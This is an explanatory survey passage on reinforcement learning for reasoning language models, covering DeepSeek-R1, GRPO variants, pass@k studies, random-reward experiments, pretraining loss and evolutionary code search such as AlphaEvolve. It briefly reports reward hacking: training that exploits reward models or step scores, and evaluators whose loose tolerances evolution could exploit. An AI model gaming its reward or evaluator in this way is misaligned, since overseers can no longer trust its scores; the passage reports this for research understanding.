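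The model may have seen the test problems during training. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question, but admits that this misses paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better test because it came out after training, and the later model DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of it. Another concern is that the web pages used to train the base model contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version.

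The strength of the base model matters a great deal. DeepSeek's first trials, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. For smaller models, imitation of a stronger one also worked better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. (The next section asks whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacked.)

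DeepSeek alternated between imitation learning and reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use. It used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking.

### Open recipes after R1

Lambert lists 26 technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, starting with R1. Many of these models were trained with a similar sequence of imitation and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think is the most fully documented because its developers released data and intermediate models from every stage. Later reports, such as those on Kimi K2 and MiMo-V2-Flash, also describe training for agents that use tools.

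Verma reviews the main changes to GRPO. DAPO samples further problems to replace groups whose attempts all got the same score. Dr. GRPO corrects a bias towards long answers. In the objective above, dividing by $|o_i|$ spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token of a longer one gets a smaller penalty. GSPO computes the probability ratio for a whole attempt instead of each token, which keeps training stable in models that send each token through only part of the network. In on-policy distillation, a small model writes the attempts and a stronger model supplies the target probabilities for each token. Verma cites the Qwen team, which reached a leading mathematics score this way with about a tenth of the computation of reinforcement learning.

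### Search inside one answer and across several

A language model can use its chain of thought to search within a single answer, trying an approach, checking the result and going back if it finds a mistake. The policy itself chooses when to check or start again, unlike in AlphaZero, where the search was a separate program with fixed rules. Training on the final result can improve those choices.

Guo and colleagues counted words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became common after step 8,000. The reward did not depend on such words. But DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on a large amount of mathematical and programming text, which may already have included this style of reasoning.

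Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that GRPO can also damage this search. GRPO gradually eliminated low-probability uses of words such as "wait" and "however", which often open a new line of reasoning. Performance levelled off and then collapsed. When they protected these unlikely words, a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps.

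DeepSeek-R1 also searches longer on harder problems. On competition problems from 2024, it used under 7,000 tokens of reasoning on easy problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. Overall, it solved 61.8% of the problems with an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did not reason at length, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used about 11,400 tokens, more than R1, but barely improved the result. Each answer was generated independently, so it could not build on the others or correct their mistakes.

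Comparing parallel attempts still helps a model that reasons well. On AIME 2024, R1 solved 79.8% of problems with one attempt and 86.7% by majority vote over 64. At least one of the 64 attempts was correct for 90.0% of problems, so choosing answers with a perfect verifier instead of by vote would have added only about 3 percentage points.

### Why tree search in the style of games failed at DeepSeek

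DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero's training loop. The language model divided its answers into marked steps, and a Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model, looked for good sequences of steps. The company then trained the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. Guo and colleagues report two obstacles to scaling this up.

The first is the number of possible continuations. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that typically has over 100,000 entries, and an answer may run to thousands of tokens. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes a choice between treating each token as a move, which makes the tree very deep, and treating each reasoning step as a move, which gives far more possible moves at each point. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each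 position in the tree, but the model then got stuck on answers that were only locally best.

The second obstacle is the value model, which guides every step of the search. DeepSeek could not train one that evaluated unfinished answers well enough for repeated rounds of training to keep improving the language model.

A search can do without a value model by completing each unfinished answer many times, but this is expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tried it on one mathematics problem. A single search tree used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and could take half an hour.

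Guo and colleagues caution that their failure doesn't prove tree search cannot work in training, and that it can still improve a model's answers after training. *DeepSearch* (2025) later used tree search in training with verifiable rewards, with steps of 256 tokens and at most about 64 steps per answer. Longer steps made the search less likely to find correct solutions, and shorter ones wasted time rereading the same text. But that training lasted only 100 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, so it doesn't show whether the method scales.

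### Sharing one result among hundreds of actions

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by reading files, editing code and running commands until it has repaired a program. A test suite may then return a single 0 or 1 for several hundred actions. Working out which actions contributed to the success or failure is called the credit assignment problem.

GRPO, as described in *DeepSeekMath*, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it does not distinguish useful actions from harmful ones. If an agent takes 200 sensible actions and ruins the result with one bad edit, training makes all 201 less probable. The method relies on averaging over many attempts, since useful actions appear more often in successes than in failures.

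The smaller an action's effect on the result, the more attempts it takes to detect. Suppose an agent succeeds 25% of the time, and one choice raises that to 35%. After about 150 attempts with the choice and 150 without it, the 10-point gap is twice its statistical uncertainty. If the choice adds only 1 point, reaching the same certainty takes about 15,000 of each. Each attempt also takes much longer than a mathematics answer, because the agent has to wait for its tools and tests.

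One remedy is discounting, which gives an action less credit the further it comes before the reward. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an action 300 steps before the end gets about 5% of the credit. This reduces noise, but it also gives little credit to early decisions that may determine everything after them, such as which part of the software to examine.

A value function could compare the agent's chances of success before and after each action, but it must learn them from the same rare final results. The other option is to reward intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* found that scoring each reasoning step trained a small model better than scoring only the final answer. DeepSeek later abandoned step scores for R1, partly because the policy could learn to exploit them.

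## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training may have taught the model to solve problems that the base model could not, or it may mostly have raised the success rate on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. Accuracy on one attempt per problem would rise in both cases, so researchers compare the two models on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only raises the success rate on problems the base model can already solve, the base model should catch up as k grows.

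Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but the base model overtakes it when each gets 14 attempts. Researchers call this pattern "sharpening". They use "expansion" for cases where training also raises pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, at large k.

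The test has two weaknesses. A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and extra attempts give it more chances to do so. The result also depends on k, the number of attempts, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. Saying that the base model can solve a problem is therefore only informative if it can do so in a practical number of attempts.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

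Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to a range of open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each before and after GRPO training that rewarded correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024). On all six, the trained models scored higher when allowed few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts, even where one trained model had started nearly 30% ahead. On Minerva, which contains quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

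Programming problems and mathematics problems with images showed the same pattern. The programming result is especially convincing, since a wrong program almost never passes a full test suite by luck. For mathematics, the researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading every answer that reached the right number on GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 such problems, with sound reasoning at least once on 24 and 23 of them, respectively.

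Yue and colleagues then found that training moved many individual problems from a low success rate to one near 100%, but also increased the number of problems that the model never solved. In their own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped only slightly. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and all of them left pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Training therefore did not make the model reliable on many problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

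Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, did widen coverage. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers still solved many more problems than its base model as the number of attempts allowed per problem grew. The small network therefore had room for new ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning must have failed to find. But DeepSeek had trained R1 partly by reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model, so the comparison doesn't show where R1's reasoning first came from.

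*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Most of the early change was in the format of the answers, and a modest gain in reasoning came later and more slowly.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would overcome this limit. One of the programming models they tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400.

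### Training on problems just out of reach

A base model's training text is usually too large and too poorly documented for anyone to know which skills it covers. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. The data consisted of arithmetic word problems whose difficulty depended on the number of operations needed. They trained small models of 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them further with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They tested each model on easier and harder problems, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

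On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the base model already solved nearly all of them given enough attempts. On harder problems, pass@128 rose consistently, by up to 42%, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the base model had seen. The benefit extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

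GRPO gives the model no training signal when a group of attempts all succeed or all fail, so the useful problems are those the model solves occasionally. As it improves on them, it starts to solve harder problems occasionally too, and training can move on to those.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model could apply its skills to stories with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skills when the new setting made up none or 0.1% of the original training data. When it made up 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the base model had seen only two-operation problems in that setting.

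They argue that this reconciles the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which the base models' training data covered heavily, while studies that found large gains used puzzles that the data barely covered. The explanation fits both sets of results, but the evidence for it comes from a tiny model with one type of skill.

Reinforcement learning also expands what some larger models can solve. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects mathematics problems that base models fail to solve and measures the share that a trained model solves within 1,024 attempts. One 7-billion-parameter model, trained with settings that encouraged exploration, solved 21%. Part of any such gain is chance. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 1,024, and it might well succeed in a second run.

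The length of training may also matter. *BroRL* (2025) credits ProRL, another 2025 project, with showing that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. *BroRL* instead tests sampling more attempts per problem at each training step. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows coverage, as the model concentrates on what already works, and later widens it. But *MATH-Beyond* compared two versions of the ProRL model and found that the second version's extra training raised its score by only 1.5%.

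A fall in the average can also hide newly solvable problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early on. As training continued, the model stopped solving a larger number of problems within 256 attempts, so pass@256 fell overall. Training on problems that the model already solved most of the time was the most harmful. This suggests that some of the narrowing Yue and colleagues measured came from practising easy problems for too long.

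Another explanation is that most pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), which already captures the possible gains. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Earlier fine-tuning can't fully explain the pattern, though, because Yue and colleagues also started their mathematics runs from base models and saw coverage shrink. Their trained models stayed ahead until the number of attempts per problem reached the tens or hundreds, so a test that stops at 32 attempts could miss the loss.

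### What worked examples add

If a model never succeeds at a problem, a few worked examples may provide the first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this idea in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find which ones it could barely solve and which it couldn't solve at all. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that boundary, ran ordinary GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times.

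Across five starting models, the new method raised average pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the new method solved 226 of these. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, because the trained models also failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

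There is reason to doubt the size of these gains. One of the starting models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt. In DeepSeek's tests, a larger model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. The testing conditions may have handicapped the starting models, for example by cutting off long answers, so part of the improvement may be adaptation to those conditions. Because the training also used the teacher's solutions, the experiment tests imitation and reinforcement learning together.

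Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. A model with 3 billion parameters had to diagnose faults in the training of AI models, and a program scored its answers, giving partial credit. On a scale of 0 to 100, the base model averaged 30.9 on the harder test problems. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 correct answers raised this to 82.8. Adding reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the score by 0.22 points on the main problem types, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 0.33 points on problems with unfamiliar wording. GRPO without supervised fine-tuning reached only 32.5.

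The errors left after fine-tuning were mostly systematic. On 95 of the 160 problems that the fine-tuned model did not solve perfectly, its three attempts earned identical scores, and GRPO learns only from differences between attempts. The experiment was very small (60 training steps, at a total cost of $8.69), and its worked examples were perfect, which is rare in practice. It shows that reinforcement learning can add almost nothing when good examples exist, but unsolved problems have no such examples.

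### A theoretical limit on discovery

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, discuss a theorem that Foster and others proved in 2025. It concerns training that rewards correct answers but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, as the GRPO objective does through its last term. In the worst case, the number of attempts $T$ needed to find a nearly optimal policy is at least of the order of

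$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}, \qquad C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy under the penalty. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how much more probable an answer is under the best policy than under the base model.

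Suppose the base model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, the reward for it is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The best policy would write the proof nearly every time, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about a million. The other term, $e^{20}$, is about 485 million. Training therefore needs roughly a million attempts, about as many as finding the proof by sampling the base model, so in such a case reinforcement learning has no advantage over pass@k for discovering the answer.

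But this is a worst case, in which nothing the model learns from one problem makes another easier. Zhang and colleagues found instead that practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved results on longer ones. AlphaZero started from random play, yet it found moves far better than any it could have reached by sampling its first network.

Yuan and Xie attribute part of the gap between AlphaZero and language models to the form of the input. AlphaZero's network takes in the current position, whereas a language model takes in everything it has written so far, including its mistakes. Their example is a combination lock that needs 10 correct choices in a row, where a wrong choice sends the player back to the start. A small network given its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps. One given only its past choices had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps.

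They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles in both ways, using a separate model to track the current state. On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, the model scored 2.5 with the full history and 76.1 with the current state. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, it scored 0.2 and 75.0. On Sudoku, where the usual method already scored 92.3, the change added less than 5 points. The same algorithm can therefore hit a ceiling or pass it, depending on how the designers present the task. These puzzles have an exact current state, however, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be for an essay or a legal argument.

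### Improvement from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a base model can already do, the reward might not need to be very informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers and 24.1 from rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution.

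The researchers traced much of the gain to the model's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it had no way of running. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with uninformative rewards made the model use this better method more often, raising the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%.

Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down, so it is not obvious why they would strengthen any habit. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to the clipping in GRPO's objective, which removes the benefit of changing a token's probability by more than about 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, to 1.0, so clipping never limits an upward push, but it does limit a downward push once the probability reaches 0.72. Over many random updates, tokens that were already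 very likely become more so.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from incorrect rewards to the model having seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated calculations, which it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that the training data were contaminated and attributes the gains to random updates that change how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, points out that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and treats the question as open.

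Random rewards gave Llama models and OLMo2 little or no gain, or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after all of these models were trained, uninformative rewards changed the Qwen model's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to study how a base model's potential develops. They took copies of OLMo-2 that its developers had published from different stages of training, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. With copies saved after the developers had begun a further stage of training on more task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also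 reached high accuracy.

Two of these copies had 3.5% accuracy before reinforcement learning. After training with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. A base model's score can therefore be a poor predictor of how much reinforcement learning will improve it. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and rewarded the answers at random. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, the improvement must have come from skills the model already had.

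### Prediction and ability in the leading models

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of reinforcement learning. For the leading models, the best public evidence is a set of figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. In the accompanying post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that training a network to predict a very large body of text creates its abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then elicit them. (David Silver and Richard Sutton hold nearly the opposite view, which a later section discusses.)

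Pachocki's measure is log-perplexity, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Base models are trained to reduce this quantity, which is also called the loss. OpenAI measures it on its own code. The third column below converts the figures into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

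| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain of thought |
| Model behind the first major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Not yet known |

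Small differences add up over a long text. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 multiplies the probability of an average 100-token passage by $e^{23}$, or about ten billion. In terms of the theorem above, a model that predicts better is likely to give more probability to good answers, so reinforcement learning has less searching to do. These figures come from one company's code, though, so they are only a rough guide to proofs or essays.

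METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the perplexity figures as evidence that pretraining is still producing gains.

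But the flat part of the curve is a problem for Pachocki's view. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though the two models came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other training after the base model, and from the shift to models that reason at length.

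That progress was large. METR estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, and implies about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. METR warns that its recent estimates are very noisy, but noise can't explain a 90-fold increase.

Pachocki partly concedes the point, listing among the weaknesses of his measure that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases ability without reducing perplexity. He replies that GPT-4 could already reason productively in this way, and that this led OpenAI to develop the skill in later models.

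For long tasks, eliciting an ability the base model already had and creating a new one may be the same thing in practice, because a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose a task takes 300 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds about once in 5 million attempts. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 22% of the time. Reinforcement learning would only have made the model more reliable at steps it could usually do, yet sampling the base model would almost never have produced the finished task.

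It is hard to say how much of the recent increase in model capabilities came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that its index of the best models' capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, it warns that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which would be some evidence that it contributed to the faster progress elsewhere.

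OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort comparisons of loss with earlier models. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the set of held-out text is small.

### What the 2026 mathematical results show

OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Pachocki writes that once the company moved to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began getting solutions one after another.

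Nobody had solved these problems, so no training text contained the answers. The results show that a system trained largely on human writing can produce mathematics that no human has written. These results don't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose ceiling was the set of answers a base model can produce in many attempts. That set can include proofs that appear nowhere in the training text, since a network that has learned many methods can combine them in new ways.

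It is less clear which part of the system the new ideas came from. The base model might already have been able to write the proofs in rare cases. Reinforcement learning might have taught it to sustain a long argument, notice errors or try unusual approaches. Search might have found a rare success among many attempts.

The timing supports Pachocki, since OpenAI gave its earlier models open problems too, and the breakthrough came with a better predictor. But Mowshowitz objects that everything about these models keeps improving over time, so the lower loss and the new mathematical ability could have appeared together without one causing the other. Experiments by Mao and colleagues suggest how both stages of training could be essential. In their tests, training the base model further greatly increased what the same reinforcement learning could achieve, even when the model's score before reinforcement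 learning had not changed. A better predictor could likewise produce a sudden jump in mathematical ability by letting reinforcement learning find proofs it could not have found from a weaker starting point.

Two experiments would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. One is to apply the latest reinforcement learning to an older base model, such as GPT-4's, and test the result on the same problems. The other is to sample the new base model millions of times on each problem before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki's post reports neither. The second would take a lot of computation, but a program that checks formal proofs could pick out a correct one without a mathematician reading the failures.

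## Evolutionary search and the need for a fitness score

Sampling a model a million times means starting from scratch a million times, so the near misses are wasted. Evolutionary search keeps the near misses and builds on them. It works on a population of candidates, which can be anything a computer can copy, alter and test, such as a set of network weights, the shape of an antenna or a piece of code. The search repeats four steps:

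1. It gives each candidate a score, called its fitness.
2. It keeps the candidates with better scores and discards most of the others.
3. It makes altered copies of the survivors, either by changing one at random (mutation) or by combining parts of two (crossover).
4. It adds the copies to the population and starts again.

Suppose a good design needs ten improvements, and one random change in 1,000 produces the next one. If the score rises with each improvement, the search can keep each one and look for the next, which takes about 10,000 tries in total. If the score stays at zero until all ten are in place, selection can't favor designs that have only some of them, so the search has to find all ten at once, which takes about $10^{30}$ tries.

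Unlike the policy gradient, evolution doesn't need to calculate how each parameter affects what a network does, so it can work on ordinary code, which has no gradient. The drawback is that a mutation has to be tried before anyone knows whether it helps, whereas a gradient gives a direction for billions of parameters at once.

The two methods also store what they learn in different places. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, so practice on one problem can help with another. Evolutionary search keeps what it learns only in the surviving candidates, so a population evolved to pack circles into a square is no help in scheduling trains.

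### Language models as the source of changes

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it. A language model that has read a lot of code makes more sensible changes. If one change in 20 helped instead of one in 1,000, ten improvements would take about 200 tries.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied this idea in FunSearch, a DeepMind system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They used it on several problems, including the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension such that no three points form a line. (The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, and at most 20 of its 81 cards can be chosen without including a valid set.) The language model wrote a short function that gave each point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points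 in that order and added every one that didn't complete a line. The fitness was the number of points in the final set. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496.

In May 2025 DeepMind followed this with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). *The Little Scientist* (2026) notes that FunSearch altered short fragments of code, while AlphaEvolve evolves entire codebases in several programming languages and can optimize for several objectives at once.

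*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. The user writes instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then picks earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, and the language model proposes changes. The system runs and scores the new code, and adds only the best correct programs to the database.

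A database that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with near copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can avoid this with an island model, which evolves separate populations side by side, or with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program in each of many categories, such as short and long programs.

The language model's weights stay the same throughout. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve.

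For many problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer instead of evolving the answer directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this is useful because one compute-intensive call to the language model produces a search strategy that ordinary processors can then run many times, with little compute per run.

### Two results from AlphaEvolve

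Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice brings the 4 by 4 case down to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. (An earlier DeepMind system had beaten Strassen's method, but only for matrices of zeros and ones.)

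Large matrices can be split into blocks and the method can be applied again at each level, so the saving compounds. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve evolved the program that searched for multiplication methods. Its evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. Because of the second figure, a program that reached 49 more reliably counted as progress, even before any program reached 48. Anyone can verify the final method by multiplying out its formulas.

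The second result is about Ramsey numbers. R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests at which a party must include either 3 people who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers to each other. Finding a party of 60 with neither shows that R(3,13) is at least 61. In March 2026 the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reported (*AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*) that AlphaEvolve had raised five such lower bounds by one each, including those for R(3,13), from 60 to 61, and R(4,15), from 158 to 159.

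When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, it reported that the system had improved on the best known result for about a fifth of the more than 50 open problems it was given.

### Successors in 2026

*LabBook* (2026) traces the development of evolutionary search from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to ShinkaEvolve, CodeEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX. The later systems change how they choose parents, keep variety or divide up their computing budget. CodeEvolve is open source, and its developers report that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 problems.

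Other projects have removed much of the evolutionary machinery. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses a single Python script that keeps only the current best program, instead of a database of candidates, and calls the language model once per round. It broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28. *AgentDiscover* (2026) goes further and lets a coding agent run the whole search and decide what to try next. The agent's context is cleared periodically, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas.

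Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026) describes another agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that wrote and rewrote its own program for fitting 27 circles of any size into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The agent reached 2.685979, beating a record of 2.685350 that had stood since 2011. The gain was only 0.023%, and the record may have lasted because few people tried to beat it.

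*GAE* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) combines evolution with reinforcement learning. It uses GRPO to train the language model on the scores of its own proposals while the search is running, so both the surviving programs and the model's weights retain what the search has found.

These systems differ greatly in design, but all of them kept an automatic evaluator. This suggests that a strong enough language model can take over choosing what to vary and what to keep, but still needs an external check on which attempts worked.

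### What the evaluator has to supply

The evaluator must first run without a person. In *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* (Scientific American), Oxford mathematician Simon Frieder said AlphaEvolve would probably apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can present as problems to solve with code.

The fitness score must also be quick to compute, because the total processing time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Scoring 10,000 programs at ten minutes each takes about 1,700 processor hours, which a thousand processors can finish in under two hours.

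The score should also distinguish between imperfect candidates. In the Ramsey problem, an evaluator that returned only "valid" or "invalid" would give every early attempt the same score. Counting the remaining forbidden groups gives the search a number to reduce. Chen and Cheng list sparse scores for whole programs as one of the main bottlenecks in this kind of search. *The Little Scientist* tries to get more information from each evaluation by reporting how a program did on every test case and asking the language model to predict why its next change should help.

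Finally, the score must stay correct for candidates that evolution has selected for scoring well. If a circle-packing evaluator for a square with sides of length 1 ignored overlaps of up to 0.0001 to allow for rounding, every radius could grow by 0.00005. With 27 circles, this would add about 0.00135 to the sum of the radii without any real improvement. That is twice the margin by which Cognizant's agent beat the record.

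### When a rising score leads away from the goal

A score can be exact and still lead a search into a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls such a score deceptive and gives the Chinese finger trap as an example. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and escaping requires first pushing them together.

One experiment tested the problem by evolving a small neural network to control a simulated robot in a maze. In the ordinary version, a robot's fitness was higher the closer it finished to the goal. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored better than a robot that had started along the correct, longer route.

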